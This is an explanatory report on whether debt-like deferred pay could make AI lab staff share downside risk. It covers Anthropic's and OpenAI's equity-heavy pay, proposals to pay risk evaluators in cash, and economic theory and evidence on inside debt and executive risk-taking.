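# Debt-like deferred pay that makes AI lab employees share downside risk

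## What debt-like deferred pay is and how AI lab staff are paid today

Debt-like deferred pay is a fixed sum that an employer promises to pay an employee years later, backed only by the employer's ability to pay. Suppose an AI company promises an engineer $100,000 in five years. If the company is solvent then, the engineer gets the full amount, however well or badly the company did in between. If it has gone bankrupt, the engineer joins the other creditors and gets whatever fraction of the debt the remaining assets can cover, possibly nothing. Economists have mostly studied this kind of pay among chief executives and bankers. In theory, someone who loses money when the employer fails, but gains nothing when its share price soars, will think like a lender and take fewer gambles. The same reasoning could in principle apply to AI labs, whose staff receive much of their pay in company stock.

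The company could instead have given the engineer $100,000 of its shares, or options to buy $100,000 of them. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set today (the exercise price), so it is worth using only if the share price rises above the exercise price. The table compares the three kinds of pay across three futures. It assumes that the share price moves in line with the firm's value, that the exercise price equals today's share price, and that creditors recover an illustrative 30 cents on the dollar if the firm fails.

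| What the engineer holds | Firm's value triples | Firm's value halves | Firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred cash of $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Shares worth $100,000 today | $300,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Options over $100,000 of shares | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |

In a bankruptcy, an engineer with deferred cash may still collect something, while shareholders usually get nothing because they come after every creditor. But when the firm triples in value, the deferred cash pays no more than before. If the firm gives up a stable future for an even chance of tripling in value or failing, the average payout on the shares rises from $100,000 to $150,000, while the average payout on the deferred cash falls to $65,000. The formal argument that deferred cash encourages caution starts from this difference.

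The table overstates the value of deferred cash because it compares face amounts. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a promise of $100,000 in five years is worth only about $78,000 today, and an employee would reasonably ask for more to make up the gap. The table also understates the potential gain from options if the company sizes its grants by their estimated value. If each option is worth half as much as a share, a $100,000 grant covers $200,000 of stock and pays $400,000 if the share price triples.

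### Terms and designs

Economists call such fixed sums inside debt, because the creditor works inside the firm that owes the money. Pensions are also inside debt if the firm's failure would put them at risk. Legally, the engineer holds an unsecured claim, meaning that the firm has pledged no assets, such as a building, patent or bank account, as collateral. If the firm becomes insolvent, the engineer is paid only from what remains after secured and priority creditors have been paid. The recovery rate is the share of a debt that its holder still receives after a default, which is 30 percent in the example above.

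Vesting, which is easily confused with the payment date, is the point at which pay becomes the employee's to keep, even after leaving. If the engineer's $100,000 vests only at the end of the fifth year, resigning in the fourth year forfeits it, and the plan mainly serves to keep people in their jobs. If the sum vests immediately and the company pays it later, the engineer bears only a creditor's risk, because resigning the next day forfeits nothing but the engineer will still lose money if the company collapses before paying.

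An employer can also write terms that let it withhold or recover pay even while it is solvent. Malus means cancelling deferred pay before the employer hands it over. Clawback means taking back pay the employee has already received, which tends to be harder because the employee may have spent it.

Plans that put deferred pay "at risk" therefore differ in what triggers the loss. With plain deferred cash, the trigger is insolvency. The engineer's $100,000 stays intact even if the company loses half its value, cancels its main product and lays off a third of its staff, as long as it can still pay its debts.

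Bond-linked pay reacts sooner, because the employer promises an amount that follows the market price of its bonds, and that price falls when investors come to think default more likely, well before any default happens. A bond that will pay $100,000 in five years trades at about $78,400 if investors demand a return of 5 percent a year. If worries about the company push that rate to 9 percent, the price drops to about $65,000, and an employee whose pay follows it loses 17 percent. If the company instead became as safe as a government paying 4 percent, the price would rise by only about 5 percent. The contract has to pay out before the bond matures, because a company that survives repays its bonds in full, so the final price is $100,000 whatever happened earlier.

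A third design, called malus, cancels the deferred sum if a named event occurs, such as a serious safety failure, even if the company's credit is unharmed. Its effect depends on how the contract defines the event and who decides whether it has occurred. An employer can add a malus clause to either of the other designs. But malus penalizes conduct or outcomes, and it raises different questions from a claim that loses value because the debtor is in trouble. In the rest of this report, "debt-like pay" means only plain deferred cash and bond-linked pay.

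### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay now

AI labs pay their staff in something close to the opposite of inside debt. The best figures come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, because it had to publish a prospectus when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the final prospectus lists about 1.774 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.027 billion restricted stock units. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later if certain conditions are met, typically that the employee still works there. At the offer price of $83 a share, the two pools came to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

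Few employees are probably close to that average. The prospectus gives only totals, not a breakdown by employee, and the calculation leaves out taxes and the roughly $5.2 billion that holders would have to pay to exercise their options. Start dates also matter a great deal. According to The Queenslander's *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (2026), a Reuters report, options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents, against $2.91 for all options outstanding in September 2026. Headcount grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 that September, so at least four in five employees had been there for less than two years. Hill, a marketplace for private company shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires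 minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) reports another Hill estimate, of up to 2,800 employees with more than $10 million. These figures come from outsiders' models, and other estimates vary widely.

For Anthropic's top executives, salary is tiny compared with stock. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reported from the filing that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, have each drawn $1.4 million a year since July 2026, and that each of the seven founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares. At $83 a share, that is around $20 billion each. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but the pledges are not legally binding.

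Anthropic already defers a great deal of pay. The stock units alone were worth about $85 billion at the offer price, and none had met the length-of-service condition on the day of the listing. Deferred pay of a fixed amount would be new to these employees.

They can also turn stock into money fairly quickly. The Queenslander's report says that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell up to another 35 percent after the company publishes its results for 2026. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) also reports the 10 percent limit. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first-day limit at 315 million shares, including those held by former employees, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders. Those shares were worth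 about $26 billion at the offer price. Nobody outside the company knows how much the holders sold.

Some had sold shares earlier. Anthropic's first buyback, in 2025, let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20 percent of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company arranged another sale in early 2026.

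OpenAI has used such sales more often. By June 2026 it had completed at least eight in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, and it was planning another at a valuation of $730 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. OpenAI's pay is as heavy in stock as its rival's. Its financial projections for investors put stock-based pay at $1.5 million per employee in 2025, Quartz reported, following The Wall Street Journal. With about 4,000 staff, that comes to roughly $6 billion a year, about half of the company's revenue. OpenAI also dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months before their stock began to vest. Competition for researchers seems to be pushing labs toward faster access to pay, which works against any plan to have staff wait five years for a fixed sum.

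Each dollar added to Anthropic's share price adds a dollar to the value of every stock unit and of every option whose exercise price is below the share price, or about $2.8 billion across the whole pool. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to Cameron, and at $88.30 on the next, according to MarketWatch. That fall reduced the pool's value by roughly $25 billion.

The holder of a new stock option has a lot to gain and almost nothing to lose, as the table's bottom row suggests. Anthropic's longer-serving staff, however, already share the company's downside, in the sense that they lose money when the share price falls. An option with an exercise price of $2.91 is worth about $80 when the share trades at $83. If the share price halves, the option is worth $38.59, so the holder has lost 52 percent, much as a shareholder would. Unlike creditors, these employees also gain from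 anything that raises the valuation, and at an AI lab that plausibly includes releasing stronger models sooner.

### Whether any lab uses deferred cash

The published accounts of Anthropic's pay mention no deferred cash plan. Gerut's article and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) both draw on the pay disclosures in the company's filings and describe salaries, options and stock units. Anthropic's *Form 5500* (2025), a yearly retirement plan return, shows that the company has a 401(k), a standard American retirement account. A 401(k) does not count as inside debt because its money is held in a trust that the employer's creditors cannot reach.

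This is decent evidence about the executives and weaker evidence about everybody else. US disclosure rules require detailed pay tables only for a few top officers, and Anthropic's tables cover only two of its seven founders, the Amodeis. A plan for a few dozen senior researchers could exist without appearing there. Reporting on OpenAI describes stock, but the company has not yet published a prospectus that would settle the question. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups are part of large listed companies, where plans that let senior people postpone part of their salary or bonus are fairly common, so their pay can't be inferred from Anthropic's. No AI lab is publicly known to use debt-like pay to make its staff more careful.

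If Anthropic issued such promises, their risk would depend on its finances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power.

### Proposals to change lab pay for safety reasons

Proposals to change how labs pay people have so far focused on removing equity from pay. In 2024 Adam Scholl, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that nearly all staff at AI companies receive a substantial part of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the people responsible for warning of danger stand to lose very large sums by doing so. Scholl proposed paying these risk evaluators in cash instead.

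The most serious objection to this is that an evaluator with a large stake loses money by calling for a halt, which gives colleagues good reason to believe the call is sincere. Evaluators on ordinary contracts may also find it easier to keep the rest of the company's trust than a group with its own pay scheme. One reply was that a company should respond to risk estimates according to rules it set in advance, and that its risk management has already failed if its response depends on how much the evaluator lost by speaking up. The objector accepted that as an ideal and doubted that real companies would live up to it, but still favored cash. Cash seems the better choice for anyone who thinks stock is likely to bias evaluators, because a biased evaluator may never call for the halt.

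A narrow version of the change would cover company leaders, safety staff and the testers who attack models to find their faults. Others wanted no technical or policy employee to hold a stake in profits, arguing that many people besides the official evaluators shape what a lab does. One estimate at the time was that replacing stock with cash for a thousand mid-level employees would cost about $600 million a year. At OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025, it would cost $1.5 billion for the same number of people.

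People discussing Scholl's proposal also suggested more unusual schemes. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI arrives safely and greatly improves the world. Another would pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone who needs an income in the meantime, and people who work without a proper salary may be rewarded in some other way, possibly by someone with different aims.

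Anthropic already applies a version of Scholl's principle, but to the people who elect most of its board rather than to its risk evaluators. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose "financially disinterested trustees" have the general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. But employees hold a special class of voting stock, and in Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, what employees stand to gain or lose matters for control of the company as well as for the quality of its risk assessments.

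None of these ideas makes the employee a creditor. An evaluator paid an ordinary cash salary has no stake in the share price and, apart from the job itself, little stake in whether the company survives. Deferred cash would also remove the stake in the share price if it replaced stock, but it would add a loss if the company failed. This could bring back a milder form of Scholl's problem. A stockholder has a reason to keep quiet about anything that would lower the valuation, while a holder of deferred cash has a reason to withhold only warnings serious enough to threaten the company's solvency, though those may be the warnings that matter most.

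## Theory: why a fixed claim on the employer should make its holder cautious

The case for paying people as creditors starts from an old worry that borrowers will gamble with other people's money. As an extreme example, the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000, because the owner would then favor projects with an enormous payoff and hardly any chance of success. The owner would keep most of the gain if such a project worked, while the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. Economists use the term risk-shifting for gambles like this, which benefit shareholders at creditors' expense.

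The problem can arise with much less debt than that. Suppose a firm owes its lenders $60 million and must choose between two projects. The safe project leaves the firm worth $100 million for certain. The risky one leaves it worth $150 million or $30 million with equal odds, so $90 million on average. The table shows who gets what, in millions of dollars, ignoring interest.

| | Safe project | Risky project, good outcome | Risky project, bad outcome | Risky project, average |
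|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | 100 | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Lenders | 60 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Shareholders | 40 | 90 | 0 | 45 |

The risky project destroys $10 million of value on average, and the shareholders still prefer it, because their stake rises from $40 million to $45 million. Their $5 million gain is the lenders' $15 million loss minus the $10 million that disappears. Jensen and Meckling wrote the same relation in general form:

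S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

Here S is the value of the shares, B the value of the debt and V the value of the whole firm, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the risky one. Shareholders gain from the risky project whenever it reduces the value of the debt by more than it reduces the value of the whole firm. Shares in an indebted firm work like a stock option, because shareholders can in effect buy the firm from its lenders by repaying the debt, or walk away if the firm is worth less than the debt. This option becomes more valuable as the firm's future becomes more uncertain.

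If a manager owns 1 percent of the shares, those shares are worth $400,000 under the safe project and $450,000 on average under the risky one. A manager who cares only about the average chooses the risky one.

Lenders can anticipate the gamble, and if they do, they will lend only $45 million in return for a promise of $60 million. The owner then has $90 million in total (the $45 million loan plus shares worth $45 million), whereas a believable promise to choose the safe project would have brought $100 million. The shareholders therefore bear the cost of the gamble, which gives them a selfish reason to want a manager whom lenders trust. The loan could instead include restrictions on the firm, but Jensen and Meckling thought these would have to cover most of what the firm does to protect lenders fully.

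### How much debt reverses the choice

A colleague, David Henderson, asked Jensen and Meckling why their analysis left out debt held by managers. They admitted that they had not found a satisfactory way to include it but sketched an answer. A manager who holds the same fraction of the firm's debt as of its shares gains nothing by moving wealth from lenders to shareholders. With 1 percent of each, the manager in the example effectively owns 1 percent of the whole firm, a stake worth $1 million under the safe project and $900,000 on average under the risky one.

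A smaller debt claim is enough to stop this particular gamble. The risky project adds $50,000 to the average value of the manager's shares and takes $15 million from the lenders as a group. If the manager held one third of 1 percent of the debt, or $200,000 of the $60 million, their share of the lenders' loss would be $50,000, which would cancel the gain on the shares. With any more debt than that, the manager does better by rejecting the project.

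Suppose the firm owes the manager $300,000 of the $60 million as deferred cash. The safe project gives the manager $400,000 in shares and the full $300,000 in deferred cash, for a total of $700,000. The risky project gives the manager shares worth $450,000 on average and deferred cash of either $300,000 or $150,000, which averages $225,000. The total averages $675,000, so the manager chooses the safe project.

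Researchers measure a manager's position with relative leverage, which is the manager's ratio of inside debt to equity in the firm divided by the firm's ratio of debt to equity. In this example, the manager's ratio is 300,000 / 400,000, or 0.75, and the firm's is 60 / 40, or 1.5, so relative leverage is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. Dividing the manager's share of the debt (0.5 percent) by the manager's share of the equity (1 percent) gives the same number. A manager who holds equal fractions of the firm's debt and equity, as in Jensen and Meckling, has a relative leverage of 1.

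The relative leverage needed to deter a gamble depends on how much value the gamble destroys. If the good outcome were $168 million instead of $150 million, the risky project would destroy only $1 million on average, and shareholders would gain $14 million. Relative leverage would then have to exceed 14/15, or about 0.93. A little debt is enough to deter gambles that destroy a lot of value, but deterring one that destroys almost none requires holding nearly equal fractions of the firm's debt and equity.

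### Why the payoff in bankruptcy matters

In *Inside Debt*, Edmans and Liu (2011) built the formal model that Jensen and Meckling had left for future work. In their model, a manager chooses between projects and decides how hard to work. They had to explain why a firm should use debt when it could simply promise a bonus for staying solvent, as earlier theorists had proposed.

The bonus works well enough for a healthy firm. In the example, a solvency bonus of more than $100,000 would stop the manager from gambling, because the risky project would halve the bonus's expected value, and that loss would exceed the $50,000 gain on the shares. The bonus fails when the firm is already heading for bankruptcy. Edmans explained why in *Pay bosses in debt*, a City A.M. column. Lenders might recover 90p in the pound from one bankruptcy and 10p from another, but the manager loses the job and the equity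 in both, and so has nothing to lose by turning a mild failure into a severe one.

Suppose the firm that owes $60 million would sell for $54 million if its manager filed for bankruptcy today. The manager could instead make a bet with a 10 percent chance of leaving the firm worth $100 million and a 90 percent chance of leaving it worth $6 million.

| What the manager holds | Files for bankruptcy now | Makes the last bet (average) |
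|---|---|---|
| Bonus of $500,000 for staying solvent | $0 | $50,000 |
| 1 percent of the shares | $0 | $40,000 |
| 1 percent of the debt | $540,000 | $114,000 |

The bet cuts the firm's average value from $54 million to $15.4 million, but it is attractive to anyone who holds only the bonus or only the shares. Edmans calls this gambling for resurrection. In an interview with the online magazine Knowledge at Wharton, he gave the energy company Enron as an example. Its managers could have told investors about their losses, but hid them in the hope that one of their gambles would pay off first.

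Debt has this advantage only if its holder expects the payout in bankruptcy to vary with how much the employer has left. If employees expect to recover nothing from any bankruptcy, however mild, deferred cash gives them the same incentives as a solvency bonus. If they expect to recover everything, perhaps because the employer has set aside money for them that other creditors cannot claim, deferred cash gives them no reason for caution.

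### Why equal shares of debt and equity are usually inefficient

Even if equal fractions of debt and equity make a manager indifferent to moving wealth between lenders and shareholders, Edmans and Liu found that they usually aren't the ideal pay package, because the manager's effort matters too. While a firm is solvent, its lenders get only their fixed sum, so almost all the value that hard work adds goes to the shareholders. A dollar paid as debt therefore does little to reward that work.

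The table shows the trade-off for three ways the firm in the first example could divide a $1 million budget for the manager's stake. The middle column shows what the manager gains by working hard enough to add $10 million to the firm's value under the safe project. The last column shows the manager's average gain or loss from switching to the risky project.

| How the $1 million is divided | Reward for adding $10 million | Result of taking the gamble |
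|---|---|---|
| All shares | $250,000 | Gains $125,000 |
| $600,000 in shares, $400,000 in debt | $150,000 | Loses $25,000 |
| $400,000 in shares, $600,000 in debt (equal fractions) | $100,000 | Loses $100,000 |

The middle package stops the gamble and rewards effort 50 percent more than equal fractions do. In a similar example from Edmans, a firm financed with 60 percent equity and 40 percent debt may do best by paying its chief executive 80 percent in equity and 20 percent in debt. The complaint that debt-like pay weakens effort is right when that pay replaces shares, so the firm should use only as much as it needs to deter bad gambles. Adding debt on top of the shares would leave the reward for effort unchanged but cost the employer more.

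The case for paying a manager in debt rather than shares is stronger when bankruptcy is likely, or when the manager's work has a large effect on what the firm's assets would fetch in a liquidation. In both situations, debt encourages effort as well as caution. If a firm is worth $40 million and owes $60 million, work that adds $10 million benefits only the creditors. A holder of 1 percent of the debt gains $100,000, while a holder of 1 percent of the shares gains nothing. Zhao, in *Inside debt and managerial risk taking*, reaches a similar conclusion for highly skilled managers, who may be able to revive a firm that has already failed. Inside debt pays them in proportion to what they save, whereas a fixed wage may pay nothing, or the same amount whatever they do.

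A mixture of debt and shares also adjusts itself to some extent, because debt becomes a larger part of it when the share price falls. The manager with $400,000 in shares and $300,000 in deferred cash has 43 percent of the total in debt. If the share price falls by three quarters while the firm can still pay its debts, that rises to 75 percent, giving the manager more reason to think like a lender just as the lenders are becoming nervous. After its government rescue, the insurer AIG used a much larger share of debt, with units whose value depended 80 percent on its junior debt and 20 percent on its common stock.

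Edmans and Liu's model favors debt-like pay for a company like AIG, but it implies that young, growing firms should pay mainly in equity, because they create most of their value through risky projects. An AI lab looks much more like a growth company than like a rescued insurer, so its shareholders would probably want little or no debt-like pay. A lab could still choose more because it wants caution for other reasons, but it would have to accept that its shareholders may be worse off.

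### Pay linked to the price of default insurance

An employer can also make managers care about default without owing them anything extra, by tying part of their pay to its credit default swap spread. A credit default swap compensates a lender if a borrower defaults, and the spread is its yearly price, which rises as investors come to think default more likely. Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2015), in *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, modeled a financial institution with shareholders, lenders, depositors and an executive. In their model, pay based on both the share price and the spread can remove the executive's motive for excessive risk.

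The arithmetic is the same as for debt. Insuring the whole $60 million would cost nothing if the firm chose the safe project and a single premium of about $15 million if it chose the risky one. The manager with 1 percent of the shares gains $50,000 from the gamble, so a contract that cuts the manager's pay by more than a third of a cent for every dollar of insurance cost makes the gamble unattractive.

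Pay tied to the firm's credit spread, like bond-linked pay, costs the manager money as soon as investors learn of a risky project, whereas deferred cash loses value only if the firm fails before the payment date. Spread-linked pay is therefore a better restraint on someone who expects to have left, and been paid, before the trouble arrives. But it works only if traders understand the risk, because the spread won't reflect a small chance of disaster that nobody outside the firm can see. Deferred cash can restrain the manager even when the market hasn't noticed the danger, as long as the manager takes it seriously.

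Bolton and colleagues also doubted that shareholders would always adopt such contracts. Shareholders benefit from a cautious manager through lower borrowing costs, but lenders must notice the caution to charge less for it. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to do so, and lenders who cannot see the risk of a rare disaster will not reward a bank for avoiding it.

Cautious pay reassures lenders only if the firm can't easily undo it, and shareholders may also be unable to commit to keeping it. Once the lenders in the example have lent the money, the shareholders stand to gain $5 million on average from the gamble, while the manager with $300,000 of deferred cash would lose only $25,000 by taking it. The shareholders could cover that loss out of their gain or have the firm pay the deferred cash early.

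### Caution in the wrong places

Holding too much of the firm's debt can make a manager refuse good projects. If the risky project's good outcome is $180 million, the firm is worth $105 million on average, $5 million more than under the safe project. A manager with 1 percent of the shares and 2 percent of the debt will turn it down, because the manager's shares gain $200,000 on average while the manager's debt loses $300,000. Jensen and Meckling foresaw this problem. They also suspected that ordinary wages already make managers somewhat cautious, since a bankruptcy can cost them their jobs, and suggested stock options to offset that caution.

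Keeping relative leverage below 1 may not be quite enough to prevent overcaution, because the manager in Edmans and Liu's model is indifferent to risk, while most people dislike it and would need less debt to become overcautious. On the other hand, the example includes only losses to lenders and shareholders. If the risky project could also seriously harm people outside the firm, refusing it might be right even at a cost of $5 million.

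Debt-like pay might also make its holder bolder while the firm is doing well. Colonnello, Curatola and Hoang (2014), in *Executive Compensation Structure and Credit Spreads*, studied a manager who dislikes risk, holds a salary, shares and inside debt, and can change the firm's riskiness from moment to moment. If the firm fails, the manager recovers this fraction of the inside debt:

recovered fraction = θ / (θ + shortfall)

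The shortfall is how far the firm's value lies below the bankruptcy threshold, and θ measures how well protected the claim is. With a shortfall of $30 million, a θ of 10 million gives a recovery of 25 percent and a θ of 270 million gives 90 percent. In the model, inside debt must be unsecured to lower the extra interest that lenders demand.

In the model, a manager with an unsecured claim takes less risk in bad times and more in good times than a manager with no inside debt. This is probably because deferred pay from a thriving firm is almost as safe as cash in the bank, and people with safe savings are more willing to take risks with their shares. The effect may be weaker for more cautious managers, since the model assumes a fairly mild dislike of risk, and deferred pay still makes default less likely overall in the model. But the extra risk-taking in good times is a problem for anyone who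 wants deferred cash to restrain the staff of a company that is growing quickly and can easily pay its debts.

### The cost of making people wait

Employees usually value deferred pay at less than it costs the employer to provide. At 5 percent interest, a promise of $100,000 in five years costs a firm about $78,000 today, but it is worth only about $50,000 to an employee who discounts future pay at 15 percent a year. The firm spends $1.58 for each dollar of value to the employee. That figure is $1.20 with a two-year wait and $2.48 with a ten-year wait.

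Part of that gap is fair payment for the risk of default, which the employee has to bear for the scheme to work. The rest is waste for the employer. A lab could reduce it by paying interest on the deferred sum or by shortening the delay, although a shorter delay also reduces the time during which staff would lose money if the company failed.

Regulators have required banks to defer part of their risk-takers' bonuses since the 2008 financial crisis, but theory suggests that such rules can weaken managers' efforts to control risk. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank that redesigns its pay contracts in response to these rules. In the model, a moderate requirement reliably increases a manager's effort to control risk only if the manager has a good enough alternative to the job. Otherwise, the effect depends on how information about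 the manager's work emerges over time. A stringent requirement always reduces that effort.

In *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements*, a conference discussion of the paper, von Thadden (2019) likened regulation of this kind to a tax on what the bank and the manager gain from their contract. Waiting before paying a bonus gives bad news time to come out, but each extra year makes the bonus worth less to an impatient manager. A bank free to choose will wait only until another year of news is no longer worth the cost. If a rule makes it wait longer, rewarding careful work becomes more expensive, and the bank may pay for less of it.

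This result concerns legal requirements, so it does not show that a lab would be wrong to adopt deferral voluntarily. It also concerns bonuses that depend on how the manager's work turns out. With plain deferred cash, nothing learned during the wait changes the payout unless the company becomes insolvent. An employer that uses it therefore has all the drawbacks of delay but only part of the benefit.

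### Doubts about fine-tuned incentives

In *The false promise of risk-reducing incentive pay*, the legal scholar Alces objects to adjusting managers' behavior with ever more elaborate pay. Alces argues that people cannot keep weighing the financial consequences of each decision across several kinds of pay, and that those who try will fall back on mental shortcuts that make all their decisions worse. This argument is more persuasive against a mix of shares, options, pensions and bonds than against a single fixed promise. But even with a single promise, the employee has to judge how a decision at work changes the odds of bankruptcy, which is hard to do for anything short of a disaster.

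Alces also points out that the right amount of inside debt keeps changing while the promise stays the same. If the firm in the example borrows another $60 million, the manager's $300,000 falls from 0.5 percent of the firm's debt to 0.25 percent, and relative leverage halves. If the firm instead repays its lenders, it still owes the manager $300,000, and Alces argues that the manager's incentives then match nobody else's. This second problem may be less serious than it sounds, because a firm with few other debts will almost certainly pay the manager in full, so the claim has little effect on how cautious the manager is, although the employer would still be paying for caution that it no longer gets.

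Alces found relatively little connection between how much companies borrow and how much inside debt they give their chief executives, and took this as a sign that companies do not use inside debt to reassure lenders. This is better evidence about why boards grant pensions and deferred cash than about how executives behave once they have them. Other researchers have tested that behavior with company data.

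### Bonuses for launching products

The manager in these models picks a project for the whole firm. Engineers at a technology company more often influence a stream of smaller decisions about what to release, and their employer may reward them for each release. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, modeled such an engineer in a paper dated 25 November. The engineer has private information about how good a new product feature is and decides whether to test it on users. The test is noisy, and the company launches the feature if the result clears a set threshold. After a launch the engineer receives:

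β + max(αθ, −r)

Here β is a fixed launch bonus, θ is now the feature's true long-run value, and α is the engineer's share of that value. If the feature turns out to be harmful, θ is negative and the engineer owes money, but limited liability caps the amount at r.

The danger of a launch bonus is that it can encourage engineers to test worthless features. Under a common statistical standard, a feature with no effect passes its test 2.5 percent of the time. With a $100,000 bonus, testing such a feature earns the engineer $2,500 on average, so the engineer will go ahead if the extra work costs less than that.

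Sharing in long-run value would solve this if the engineer shared fully in losses. Suppose a feature that has passed its test is equally likely to add $4 million or to cost the company $6 million, a loss of $1 million on average. An engineer with a 1 percent share would gain $40,000 or lose $60,000, and would prefer not to launch it. If the engineer's losses were capped at $10,000, launching it would bring the engineer an average gain of $15,000. The engineer would then share fully in gains but not in losses, as shareholders do, and the company would bear the rest of the loss, as lenders do.

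Liu and colleagues find that a launch bonus can be part of the best contract. They judged each contract by the share of the best possible profit that it guarantees the company, whatever the engineer privately knows. In their basic model, a feature has either a default value, which both sides know, or a different value that only the engineer knows. If the default value is zero, a pure launch bonus is the best contract however tight the cap, because it leaves the engineer less of the gain from tests that are barely worth running. If the default value is optimistic, the best contract depends on the cap. With a tight cap, no contract of this type guarantees the company any profit. With an intermediate cap, a bonus combined with a share of value is best, and with a loose cap, the share alone is best.

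Deferred pay could loosen the cap if the contract includes a malus clause. In the example, the engineer stops wanting to launch the bad feature once more than $40,000 is at stake. But the model measures a feature by its value to the company, so a malus clause on these terms would cost the engineer nothing if a launch made money but harmed people outside the company.

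## Company data: chief executives who hold pensions and deferred pay

Chief executives of large American companies have held debt-like pay for decades, mostly as pensions. The ordinary company pensions that the US government insures are small by chief executives' standards, so companies add an extra one for top managers, called a supplemental executive pension. It usually counts as inside debt, because the company sets aside no protected money for it. General Electric owed Jack Welch $170 million in pension and deferred pay by the time he retired as chief executive, according to *Pay Me Later* (Sundaram and Yermack, 2005). That paper is a draft of the 2007 article that started most of the research on the subject.

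A typical formula sets the annual pension at 1.5 to 2 percent of the executive's average cash pay over the last three or five years, multiplied by years of service. Someone who retires after 30 years at a rate of 1.6 percent gets 48 percent of that average each year for life. The pension's value grows quickly toward the end of a career. In Sundaram and Yermack's sample, it averaged $1.5 million for chief executives aged 51 and more than $10 million for those aged 65.

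Most of these chief executives still had much more at stake as shareholders than as creditors. Only 13 percent had a relative leverage above 1, meaning they held a larger fraction of the company's debt than of its shares. The figure was 7 percent for those in their early fifties and 22 percent for those aged 61 to 65.

Chief executives seem to consider the terms of their pensions when deciding whether to retire. Among 63-year-olds, 27 percent of those who could already draw their full pension retired voluntarily in a given year, compared with 8 percent of those who could not. Some of that gap probably reflects mandatory retirement rules that companies set at the same age.

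### Default risk and share volatility

Sundaram and Yermack studied 237 Fortune 500 companies from 1996 to 2002. They measured each company's safety by its distance to default, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which its value would have to fall before it could not pay its debts:

distance to default = (V − D) / (σ × V)

Here V is the market value of the company's assets, D is its short-term debt plus half its long-term debt, and σ is the yearly volatility of V. A company with $100 million in assets, a D of $40 million and a volatility of 20 percent is (100 − 40) / (0.2 × 100) = 3 standard deviations from default, about the sample average.

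The researchers compared the same companies and chief executives at different times, adjusting for size, borrowing and other differences. When the chief executive's relative leverage exceeded 1, the distance to default was 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations greater. On a bell curve, an increase from 3 to 3.35 standard deviations would cut the chance of default within a year from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 2,500. Real companies default more often than a bell curve implies, so these odds only illustrate the scale.

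The other estimate implies a much smaller effect. An increase of 1 in the chief executive's own ratio of pension to equity was associated with an increase in distance of 0.14 standard deviations. But the average ratio was only about 0.05 for chief executives in their late forties and 0.27 for those in their early sixties, so the usual build-up over a career would add about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1 percent of the average distance.

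The larger estimate may partly reflect how relative leverage is calculated. A company with little debt is far from default, and its chief executive also has high relative leverage, regardless of what the executive does. Sundaram and Yermack adjusted for borrowing using accounting values, but their cutoff of 1 uses market values. They also discounted each pension at the company's own borrowing cost, so a worse credit rating reduced the measured pension as the company moved closer to default. They judged this discounting effect to be minor among companies with good credit ratings.

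Better data became available when US regulators made companies report the value of executives' pensions and deferred pay, starting with pay for 2006. Cassell, Huang, Sanchez and Stuart used these figures to study 1,265 companies from 2006 to 2008 in *Seeking Safety* (2012). They found that companies whose chief executives held more inside debt had less volatile shares afterwards, spent less on research and borrowed less. These companies also operated in more lines of business and held more of their assets in liquid form. The four researchers also noted in *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) that several prominent chief executives had lost large parts of their inside debt when their companies failed in the financial crisis.

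The data show a small effect on volatility. *Risk-Adjusted Inside Debt* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2018) repeated that test on data for 2006 to 2010 and got very similar results. In one of its main estimates, doubling a chief executive's relative leverage went with about 3 percent less variance in later share returns. For a share with a volatility of 30 percent a year, that would mean a fall in volatility to about 29.5 percent.

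They got a larger figure, about 11 percent less variance, from a method meant to separate cause from coincidence. They first predicted each chief executive's relative leverage from outside factors, called instruments, and then tested whether the predicted part was related to volatility. The method works only if the instruments affect volatility solely through the chief executive's pay. Li and colleagues' instruments included the company's size and age, which are very likely connected to its share volatility in other ways. Cassell and colleagues had also used the chief executive's age, which has the same problem if people become more cautious as they get older, regardless of how they are paid.

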